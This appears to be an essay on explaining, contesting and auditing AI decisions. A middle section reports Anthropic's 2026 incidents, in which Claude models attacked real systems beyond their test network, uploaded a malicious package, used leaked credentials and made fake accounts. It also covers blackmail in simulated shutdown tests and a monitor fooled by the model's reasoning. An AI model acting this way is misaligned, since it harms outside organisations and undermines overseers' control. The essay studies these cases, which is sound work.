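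Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that post-hoc explanations cannot give affected people grounds to contest a decision. Leonelli considers a decision contestable if the person can examine the reasoning behind it and challenge a specific point in that reasoning. A LIME or SHAP explanation is an approximation, so the operator can answer a challenge by saying that the model did not reach its decision that way. Small differences in the input can also produce very different explanations, so two applicants with nearly identical files might receive different reasons for the same refusal.

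Leonelli would instead build the reasoning into the system before it decides anything. For a benefits claim, experts would first draw up a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables such as income and residency with explicit probabilities for how each depends on others. A language model would read the claimant's documents and propose values for the variables, and the network would calculate the result. The claimant could then object to a particular value or link in the network.

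The objection is strong against explanations that may not be faithful, but a counterfactual involves no approximation and can be checked by running the model again with the changed input. The applicant only needs to show that the payment was not theirs and that the decision would have been different without it, so they don't have to dispute the model's reasoning.

Leonelli has a better case when the error is in the rule itself. A minimal counterfactual mentions only features that affect the output. The Arkansas software ignored diabetes, so adding or removing it would have changed nobody's hours, and no minimal counterfactual would have mentioned it. To find the omission, someone had to read the rule, or already suspect the problem and test that feature. A claimant who could see Leonelli's network might notice that it did not include diabetes.

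However, that network would depend on a language model to turn a claimant's letter into values, and Leonelli describes this translation as the most uncertain part of the design. If the model misread the letter, it would produce a wrong value, and nobody could easily trace why. The claimant could still see the value and correct it, which is an advantage over a system that goes straight from the letter to a decision. The proposal includes a worked scenario but no test of whether real claimants find more errors with the design.

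The errors an explanation can expose therefore depend on what it covers. Counterfactuals, together with a copy of the data, are suited to finding errors of fact. To find errors in the rule, the person or an expert acting for them usually needs access to the rule itself. An objection about relevance can be based on either a counterfactual or the rule, since "no points for a short stay at your address" is enough to show someone what to object to.

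### Errors that appeals do not reach

Grounds for contesting a decision are of little use to people who never appeal. KFF, an American health policy organisation, reports in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) that customers with insurance plans from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims. Insurers upheld 56% of the appealed denials and reversed the rest. These figures cover all denials, not only automated ones. People who appeal may have unusually strong cases, so the reversal rate does not show how many of the other denials were wrong.

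If a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 1% of them appeal and half of those win, five people get their loans. The other 995 benefit only if the lender traces the cause of the five errors and reopens similar cases. CK's dispute over €10 a month suggests why so few people appeal. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. The CJEU did not answer until February 2025, and the case then still had to return to Vienna.

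A clear explanation makes a decision easier to appeal because people don't have to search for the error. It doesn't help with deadlines, legal fees or the fear of annoying an employer. The class action in Idaho overcame some of these obstacles by letting one group of lawyers and experts act for thousands of people.

Other errors would go uncorrected even if everyone appealed. Suppose the points for years at an address lower the scores of recent immigrants, who repay their loans as reliably as other borrowers. Each refused immigrant's record is accurate, and the counterfactuals they receive are true. An applicant might object that the factor is irrelevant, but could not show from a single file that it disadvantages a group. Wachter and colleagues accept that large-scale statistical analysis is generally a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

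Operators can learn more from appeals if they record the grounds for each one and compare them. A clerk who handles one complaint about a payment that belonged to someone else might see only a typing error, but ten such complaints point to a fault in how the software matches records.

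## Holding developers and operators to account

A court, regulator or outside auditor can question an organisation about its whole system, including errors that individual appeals do not reach.

### An actor and a forum

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). It is a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, the actor could be a lender and the forum a data protection authority. The consequences may be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. If no consequences were possible, the actor would merely be supplying information.

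An explanation of an AI system gives the forum some of the facts it needs to ask good questions, but it doesn't justify anyone's conduct. Suppose a faithful explanation shows that a lender's model deducts points from applicants who have only lived at their address for a short time. The authority still has to ask who chose that factor, whether anyone tested its effect on recent immigrants, and what the lender did with the result. Sometimes a forum can reach a judgement without an explanation of the system. In the Houston case, the teachers' inability to check their scores was enough for their claim to go to trial.

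Knowing that they will have to explain a system can also change what developers build. A lender that expects questions about every factor it uses might drop the factors it can't defend, keep records of its tests, or choose a model its staff can understand. Psychological research suggests that timing matters. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments in which people had to justify their judgements to others. People thought most self-critically if they learned of this before forming an opinion, and if the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy and had views they could not guess. People who learned of it after committing themselves to an opinion tended to look for arguments to defend it.

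If the same applies to companies, a developer who has to justify a design before launch is more likely to improve it than one who has to explain it after a scandal. But a developer who knows what the regulator wants to hear may build something that only looks defensible, for instance by replacing a suspicious factor with a harmless-looking one that is correlated with it.

### Can a person answer for a system's advice?

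Organisations often make an individual, such as a recruiter or doctor, responsible for each decision. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this person usually needs explanations that supply reasons. The argument has four steps:

1. When a decision based on an AI system's output goes wrong, there may be nobody who is morally responsible for it, because the developers could not foresee that output. Closing this gap often requires a person who is directly responsible for the particular decision.
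2. People are responsible for a decision only if they know enough about what they are doing.
3. Someone who decides with a system's help knows enough only if they can get an explanation of its recommendation.
4. Explanations that give reasons are especially suitable, because people can weigh those reasons against their own.

The argument is most convincing when the person and the system disagree. Suppose a recruiter thinks an applicant is strong, but the system gives a low score. Without an explanation, the recruiter can't tell whether the score reflects something important or a mistake. If the stated reason is a poor final grade, the recruiter can check the CV and see that the grade is good.

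One objection to the first step is that the firm can be responsible. It chose the system, decided how much weight to give the scores, and profits from both decisions. The law often holds companies liable for defective products without finding an individual to blame for each defect. But Baum and colleagues claim only that a responsible individual is often needed. An applicant may reasonably want someone who can answer for their particular refusal as well as for the general policy.

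The second and third steps are weaker, because ignorance does not always excuse people. A driver who takes an unlabelled pill is responsible for the crash it causes, despite not knowing what the pill would do. A recruiter who knowingly accepts scores that nobody can explain is responsible for relying on them. The lack of an explanation may therefore change what the recruiter is responsible for without removing the responsibility. If the employer demands 200 decisions an hour, much of the responsibility passes to the employer.

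The fourth step should require that the reasons be true, or at least that the person can check them. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people found one-sided arguments the most helpful explanations, although a different model had written them. A recruiter who receives an invented reason may feel well informed and still have no fair chance of catching the error. A firm could use such explanations to shift the blame onto its staff, which would strengthen Green's objection to human oversight.

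### Anthropic's explanations of its 2026 incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models were supposed to retrieve a secret from a practice network. They were told they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and left internet access open. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

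Anthropic considers the incident with Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as they regularly wrote in their reasoning. In September Anthropic withdrew this account, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It instead attributed the attacks to biased reasoning, meaning that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to recklessness, meaning that they had been willing to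 risk harm to complete a task.

The new account is based on both experiments and the models' own words. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly made that judgment only 1% of the time. The researchers also edited the record of the incident at various points and let the model continue from each one.

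| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Realistic technical details added just before the model committed to its plan | Reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% of runs, but the model went on acting outside the test network in about 45%, as before |
| A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | No uploads by the original route, though in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated one |
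| A reminder of the permitted targets, as the last thing the model read | The model stopped in 90% of runs |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | The model stopped in 40% of runs |

These results are better evidence than the model's statements because they show what changed its behaviour. They count against the July account, which implies that signs of a real target should have made the model stop. Tools that read the model's activations weakly supported the same conclusion, but Anthropic does not treat their results as decisive.

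The explanation was different for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

It is less clear how training produced this behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that flawed training tasks, which allowed or required cheating, were partly to blame. To test this, the company trained a model on 80 real tasks that models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Flawed tasks can therefore cause such behaviour, but the experiment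 does not show that they caused the incidents. Anthropic also searched its training records and found no single root cause. The records contained biased reasoning, but it did not become more common as training went on.

Anthropic has also revised its explanation of why Claude had often resorted to blackmail in simulated tests when it faced being shut down. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company at first suspected the later stages of training, but now thinks that the behaviour was already present in the pretrained model and that later training failed to suppress it. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic responded with new training material, including fictional stories in which AIs behave admirably under stress.

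After the July incidents, Anthropic moved high-risk tests to better-isolated systems and built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run. These changes did not depend on any explanation of the models, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation alone would have prevented the incidents. Other changes follow from the explanation. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a model falsely told that it has no internet access has reason to treat whatever it reaches as simulated. It also asks them to confirm that each exercise can be solved.

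The investigation also found that Anthropic's new monitors for reviewing models' written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

It is hard to tell whether newer models are safer. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

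### What outsiders could check

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did not depend on Anthropic for the basic facts of one incident, because it happened in AISI's own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval.

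*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which AISI edited the summary of earlier work from which the model resumed its task. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, the model attacked in every simulated run, although when asked directly it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. Even after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

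AISI also concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. The two organisations discussed their findings during the work, so their agreement is not fully independent, but AISI designed and ran its own experiments. AISI could not confirm why the model had developed this tendency. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured completing tasks, but say they knew too little about the training to explain it confidently.

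They also could not establish whether Anthropic had fixed the problem. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But the newer Claude models were much more likely to recognise that the scenario was a test of their alignment, and that alone may explain why they behaved better.

METR, which evaluates AI systems and their risks, examined a broader claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that severe, pervasive misalignment unnoticed by the company was very unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate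 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its argument but not test the models or inspect the underlying records. Examples found only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other readers cannot check that conclusion. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing.

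METR had much more access for its next assessments, in November, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public saw less of the evidence this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

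METR can question Anthropic and publish a judgement, but the only consequence it can impose is bad publicity. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company could revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The October review shows that METR can criticise Anthropic openly even when the company holds a veto, but it does not resolve Gyges's objection about authority.

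Giving METR more power would not solve another problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. An auditor can check whether a company filed a document on time, but has to use judgement to assess a claim that a risk is "very unlikely".

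Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript from the PyPI incident, so anyone can check the company's quotations against the original. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents, initially lasting eight weeks. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. An investigation like this could test claims about training that AISI had to leave open.

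### Explanations from an interested party

Developers looking for a fault usually want the most accurate explanation they can get. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls this a cooperative context. In an adversarial context, those giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the customer might use its explanation to claim discrimination, so it has an incentive to give one that is hard to contest.

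A lender doesn't need to lie about a decision if it can choose among several correct explanations. Take the credit formula from the earlier example, which adds 0.05 points per thousand of income and 0.1 per year at the address, and subtracts 0.8 per missed payment. The applicant again has an income of 40,000, one missed payment and four years at the address. For a formula that only adds up its terms, each feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline. The lender could use its typical approved customer as the baseline, with an income of 50,000, no missed payments and 14 years at the address. Or it could use its typical applicant, who has the same income and payment record as that customer but only five years at the address.

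| Feature | Compared with approved customers | Compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Years at address | −1.0 | −0.1 |

The short time at the address counted most against the applicant under the first baseline but hardly mattered under the second. Both columns are correct, but a lender worried about complaints from recent immigrants would prefer the second, and an applicant who sees only that column would not know that the lender had a choice of baselines.

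More complex models leave more room for such choices, because the lender can also pick the explanation method and its settings. Researchers have also produced deliberately misleading explanations in experiments. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations of individual decisions cannot serve their legal purpose when interests conflict. If society will not allow a deployer any discretion, they see no solution except to forbid opaque models in favour of interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

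A regulator could remove some of this discretion by prescribing the method and the baseline in advance. Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that testing the decisions directly would usually be better. Their argument is convincing when the examiner already knows what to look for, such as unequal treatment of immigrants. When nobody suspects the fault, such as a system's reliance on a hospital marker in X-rays, the examiner may learn from an explanation which test to run. In that case, the examiner should produce the explanation, or at least choose how to produce it.

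The same caution applies to a company's account of its own incidents. Anthropic's July explanation, a misconfigured test, was more comfortable for the company than its September explanation, a model that disregards evidence, because a test is easier to fix. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose the July explanation for this reason, and the company says it limited its early analysis so that it could disclose the incidents quickly. The September explanation deserves more weight because it was less favourable to the company and because AISI found similar behaviour in its own experiments. Anthropic's more reassuring statements, such as that this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, have less outside support.

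### Proving that a decision followed the rule

A forum does not always need an explanation to find out whether an organisation followed its own rules. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) show how an organisation can prove that it did so without revealing the rules. They argue that publishing a program's code is often undesirable, because people could exploit it, and is also not enough, because nobody can be sure that the published code made the decisions.

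Their method relies on two tools from cryptography. A commitment works like a sealed envelope. It hides its contents, but the sender cannot change them later without others noticing. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A lender could use them as follows:

1. Before it decides any cases, the lender publishes a commitment to its rule, f.
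2. For each applicant, it makes a commitment to the data it used, x, and announces the decision, y.
3. It supplies a zero-knowledge proof that y = f(x), where f and x are the rule and data in the two commitments.
4. The applicant, or anyone else, checks the proof with ordinary software.

The lender can show applicants their own data so they can check it for errors. A court can order the lender to open the commitment to the rule, and can then be certain that it is reading the rule the lender applied. For decisions that involve chance, such as a visa lottery, a similar procedure can prove that the organisation did not pick the random numbers to suit itself.

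This answers the worry about interested parties, because the proof fails if the lender departs from its rule, whatever the lender wants people to believe. But the proof doesn't show that the rule is fair. If Arkansas had committed to its home-care algorithm, it could have proved that it applied the algorithm consistently to every patient, even though the algorithm ignored diabetes. The method can also prove other properties of a rule, such as that it does not take race as an input, if someone can state them precisely. Nobody could have stated what Mythos 5 was supposed to do in that form, because whether it stayed within the exercise depends on facts about the world that cannot be calculated from the model's inputs.

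Organisations have to plan for this when they build a system, because a commitment made after the decisions cannot prove that the rule was fixed beforehand. The proofs also require far more computation than the decisions, which matters a great deal for a large neural network, though little for a short formula.

### What the EU AI Act requires providers to document

Articles 11 to 13 of the AI Act require providers of high-risk systems to prepare much of the information that a forum would ask for.

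| Article | What the provider has to do | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Write technical documentation before selling the system or putting it into use, and keep it up to date. It covers the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the data, the tests and the arrangements for human oversight | Authorities and the bodies that assess compliance |
| 12 | Build the system so that it automatically records relevant events throughout its lifetime, which helps people to identify risks and monitor its operation | Providers and the organisations that use the system |
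| 13 | Make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, and supply instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, limitations, known risks and required input data | Organisations that use the system |

None of these articles requires a particular explanation method. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe technical features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable". Article 11 comes closer to what Bovens means by justification, because it requires the provider to give reasons for its design choices before launch, when the provider can still change them.

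The provider writes this documentation itself, and for most of the listed high-risk uses it also assesses its own compliance, so the conflict of interest that Bordt and colleagues describe remains. But an authority has powers over providers that METR does not have over Anthropic. It can demand the documents, compare them with the logs and fine a provider that has broken its obligations. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

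These requirements, like the oversight duties in Article 14, start in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for regulated products. General-purpose models such as Claude have separate documentation rules, so Articles 11 to 13 apply to them mainly when a company builds one into a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants.

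## Whether testing can establish trustworthiness without explanations

Some philosophers argue that people can be justified in believing an AI system's outputs without an explanation of how it works, as long as they have good evidence that it is reliable. If so, testing and sound engineering could satisfy both of Kästner and colleagues' conditions for trustworthiness without explanations.

### Computational reliabilism

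The most developed version of this view is computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek (2018) worked it out in *Grounds for trust* for computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could check. Computational reliabilism builds on process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. For example, people can learn that it is raining by looking out of the window, even if they don't know how eyes work.

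Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it.
2. An algorithm is reliable if it tends to produce true outputs. A good record so far is not enough, because the algorithm also has to do well on suitable new cases.
3. People can establish this tendency through reliability indicators, which are evidence from outside the algorithm's inner workings.
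4. Nobody therefore has to explain how the algorithm reached a particular output.

Durán distinguishes three types of indicator.

| Type | What it covers | A system that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, comparison with real data, the past success of the same methods | Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses |
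| Scientific practice | Whether the system builds in sound concepts, theories and expert knowledge | IBM's Watson for Oncology, which often disagreed with local doctors in South Korea and Denmark |
| Social assessment | Debate, replication and trials among the people who might rely on the system | The pneumonia model, which was accurate but did not predict what doctors assumed it did |

Durán applies all three to BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for useful drugs. It picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system's search method had worked well elsewhere, and it drew on accepted knowledge about genes, diseases and drugs. Other researchers then objected that baricitinib could weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The debate helped establish which patients the recommendation suited.

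No single indicator guarantees reliability, and Durán leaves open how to weigh indicators that conflict. The distinction between evidence from inside a system and evidence from outside it is also less clear than the theory implies. BenevolentAI contains a knowledge graph, which maps how drugs, genes and diseases are related. Durán first presents this graph as a way to make the system transparent, but later counts it as evidence of good scientific practice. In the pneumonia case, researchers discovered the problem because they could read a rule about asthma.

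Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue against relying on explanations because the method that explains an opaque algorithm is usually another algorithm that nobody can fully follow, so the question becomes whether to trust the second algorithm. A reliabilist can hardly use this objection, because if good test results can justify belief in an opaque diagnosis, they can also justify belief in an opaque explanation. Researchers do test explanations, for instance by checking whether they help people predict what the system will do. Durán and Jongsma later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable.

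### The parallel with medicines

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) defends opaque systems by comparing them with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain. London argues that medicine often lacks secure knowledge of causes, so carefully verified accuracy can matter more than an explanation.

The comparison with drugs supports testing only if it is as demanding as a drug trial. A trial measures what happens to patients, whereas developers often test a diagnostic model only against the labels doctors gave to old scans. An aspirin tablet also has the same active ingredient in every hospital, while a model may receive images from a different scanner, and its developer may update it.

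*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate opaque ones, and that designers should take this into account. An accurate system does not help patients if doctors refuse to use it, though their preference is not evidence that interpretable systems are more reliable.

Doctors can disagree about what to do even when a prediction is reliable. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The doctors disagree about which risk to take, so explaining the algorithm would not end the disagreement.

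### A classifier that labelled faces "criminal"

Durán tests the theory on a notorious example. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal conviction, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network classified each face as "criminal" or "non-criminal" with an AUC of 0.954. Durán describes the network as right about 95% of the time, but AUC measures how well its scores rank the two groups, not how often its labels are right.

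Wu and Zhang checked whether the network was just memorising photos. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. This suggests that the two groups of photos differed in some way the network could detect. But the check could not show that the difference had anything to do with crime. If the people in one group smiled more, a network that detected smiles would have passed the check too.

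Durán writes that these results suggest a reliable network by most technical standards. But the network fails on scientific practice, because criminality is a social and legal category and the network used no theory of what makes someone a criminal. Durán concludes that Wu and Zhang had no justification for believing that someone was a criminal because of their face, however accurate the network was.

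Durán responds in a footnote to the objection that a network that is right so often is reliable by definition. Durán says it might do worse on a larger and more varied set of photos. It would also be less useful in the general population, even if it stayed 95% accurate on both criminals and non-criminals. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 people are criminals. The network would correctly flag 95 of them, but it would also flag 495 of the other 9,900, so only 16% of the people it flagged would be criminals.

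Durán argues that transparency does not help here, because justifying an output by citing the same functions that produced it would be circular. This is right if the explanation is meant to show that the output is true. For example, if a network predicts criminality from faces, learning that it responded to the curve of someone's mouth is no reason to think that mouths reveal criminality.

But an explanation can also be evidence against an output. Durán acknowledges in another footnote that a defender of post hoc explanation could use it to argue that the network ignored scientifically relevant features. If heat maps kept highlighting the corners of the mouth, a developer might suspect that the network was detecting smiles, and could test this without a theory of crime by using smiling and unsmiling photos of the same people.

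### Rare but serious errors

In a 2020 talk, the philosopher Paul Humphreys objected to reliabilism on the grounds that a system can be right almost every time and still make an occasional error so serious that people should stop considering it reliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of a face-matching system that has always identified the right suspect and then picks out an innocent person. One such error hardly changes the system's accuracy.

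A more accurate system can do more harm if its errors are more serious. Suppose one system makes an error in one of every 100 decisions, and each error costs €10. It loses an average of 10 cents per decision. Another makes an error in only one of every 10,000 decisions, but each error costs €1 million, so it loses an average of €100 per decision.

Durán accepts that the objection is serious and proposes four conditions for deciding whether to go on regarding a system as reliable:

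- Users should run the system again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic and not just bad luck.
- If conditions have changed, for example because people have started wearing face masks, users should suspend their belief until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system.
- If a better indicator becomes available and undermines the old one, users have to adopt it.
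- If nobody thought of the relevant indicator, the community that relies on the system should examine its serious outputs, and this community's judgement can override other evidence.

The last condition addresses cases like that of a patient called Kathryn. NarxCare, a system that doctors use to assess the risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged her because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name. Durán suggests doctors should have checked her medical history. An explanation would also have helped, since Kathryn could have recognised her pets' medicines in a list of the prescriptions behind her score.

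Rerunning the system is a weak test for many neural networks. An image classifier normally gives the same output for the same image, so even an isolated error will recur. Changing the image slightly would be more informative. The conditions also do little to prevent the first serious error, because users usually apply them after something has gone wrong or circumstances have visibly changed. Durán admits that the conditions probably do not cover every case, but points out that rare serious errors are a problem for any theory of when to believe an algorithm. This is fair, because explanations of 10,000 correct outputs might not reveal the next wrong one.

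### How many tests are enough

Rare errors are also expensive to rule out by testing. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

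p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a perfect record would have been less than 5%.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim. Even three million trials would take 250,000 hours if a radiologist needed five minutes to check each output. Testing on this scale is realistic when a computer can check the answers automatically, but not when each answer requires an expert or a year of waiting to see what happens to the patient.

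The bound holds only for the version of the system the developer tested, and for conditions like those in the test. In the X-ray example, even a million more images from the first hospital would not show how the marker model performs at the second. The bound can also hide problems in small groups. If 1% of patients have a rare condition, 3,000 trials will include only about 30 such patients. Even if the system makes no errors on those 30, its failure rate for patients with the condition could be almost 10%.

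### What a faithful explanation could add

People can sometimes find a rare failure by reading a program without running it. The Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its flight after its navigation software failed to convert a number related to its horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. The engineers had reused this code from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path. Someone who understood that line of code and knew the planned flight path could have predicted the failure.

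Durán notes that formal verification, which uses mathematics to check what a program does, would have caught the error. The theory counts formal verification as a reliability indicator, and Durán classes it as external evidence, but it too depends on examining the program itself.

Nobody can read a large neural network in this way, but developers can use a faithful explanation to decide what to test. In the X-ray example, a developer who suspects the marker can add it to 100 healthy X-rays and run the model again. The marker model would classify all of them as diseased, revealing a fault that a million ordinary tests from the same hospital could miss.

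An explanation of one output does not provide a failure rate or show that the model will treat the next patient correctly. If the developers chose the wrong thing to predict, a complete and faithful explanation may still look reasonable.

### A fault found by comparing outcomes

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a fault of this kind in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

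The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race as an input. The health system spent less on black patients than on white patients who were equally ill. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so testing them against actual costs would not have revealed the problem.

A feature attribution might not have revealed the bias either. It would probably have listed past spending and diagnoses, which look like sensible grounds for deciding who needs care. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with a different outcome, patients' health. To understand its cause, they also had to know what the developer had trained the algorithm to predict, but not how it calculated each score. When they worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as costs, the bias fell by 84%.

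This is strong evidence that people can find and repair a serious fault without explaining the model. In AuditBench, too, the most successful tools used only prompts and outputs. But someone has to choose the right outcomes to compare. The researchers needed records of patients' race and health, and a reason to compare patients by race, which the algorithm did not use as an input.

### What a responsible user needs to know

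A person using a reliable system may have no way of knowing that it is reliable. In process reliabilism, a belief can be justified because it came from a reliable process, whether or not anyone knows that the process is reliable. This does not help someone deciding whether to rely on a system. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, therefore argue that computational reliabilism has to be developed into a practical guide. They acknowledge that Durán and Formanek already ask people to give reasons for thinking a system reliable, but find the account incomplete.

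Schmidt and Blatt give the example of a rescue robot that maps radiation for the emergency services. The map is designed to show radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory the radiation may come from other sources. A police officer who knows this will be cautious even when the map shows no radiation, while one who does not may walk into danger. Both officers see the same output, but only the first forms beliefs in a reliable way. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliability has to be assessed for the person and the system together.

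They also object that "most of the time" is too vague a standard. How reliable a system must be depends on the consequences of its errors, so a radiation map must meet a much higher standard than a tool whose errors do little harm. False alarms and missed dangers may need separate limits, and developers may have to check error rates for different social groups.

Most users cannot make these assessments themselves. Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to make them, and to check users' training as well as the equipment. The certifiers would need a "construction model", which describes the system's main parts, the important design choices, the problems its developers expect and what they have done about them. Reliabilism therefore still depends on some transparency, but the information certifiers need is closer to the technical documentation the AI Act requires than to an explanation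 of each output.

Kästner and colleagues give the example of an oncologist who does not understand the cancer detector that an engineer friend built. If a competent certifier had tested the detector on similar patients, the oncologist would have good reason to believe that it usually works. The engineer might still be better at judging whether to rely on it for an unusual patient.

### When explanations justify less monitoring

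Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, treat trusting someone as relying on them with little or no monitoring. On their account, explainability fosters trust in an AI system only if it helps justify the belief that the system is trustworthy and this belief leads people to monitor the system less.

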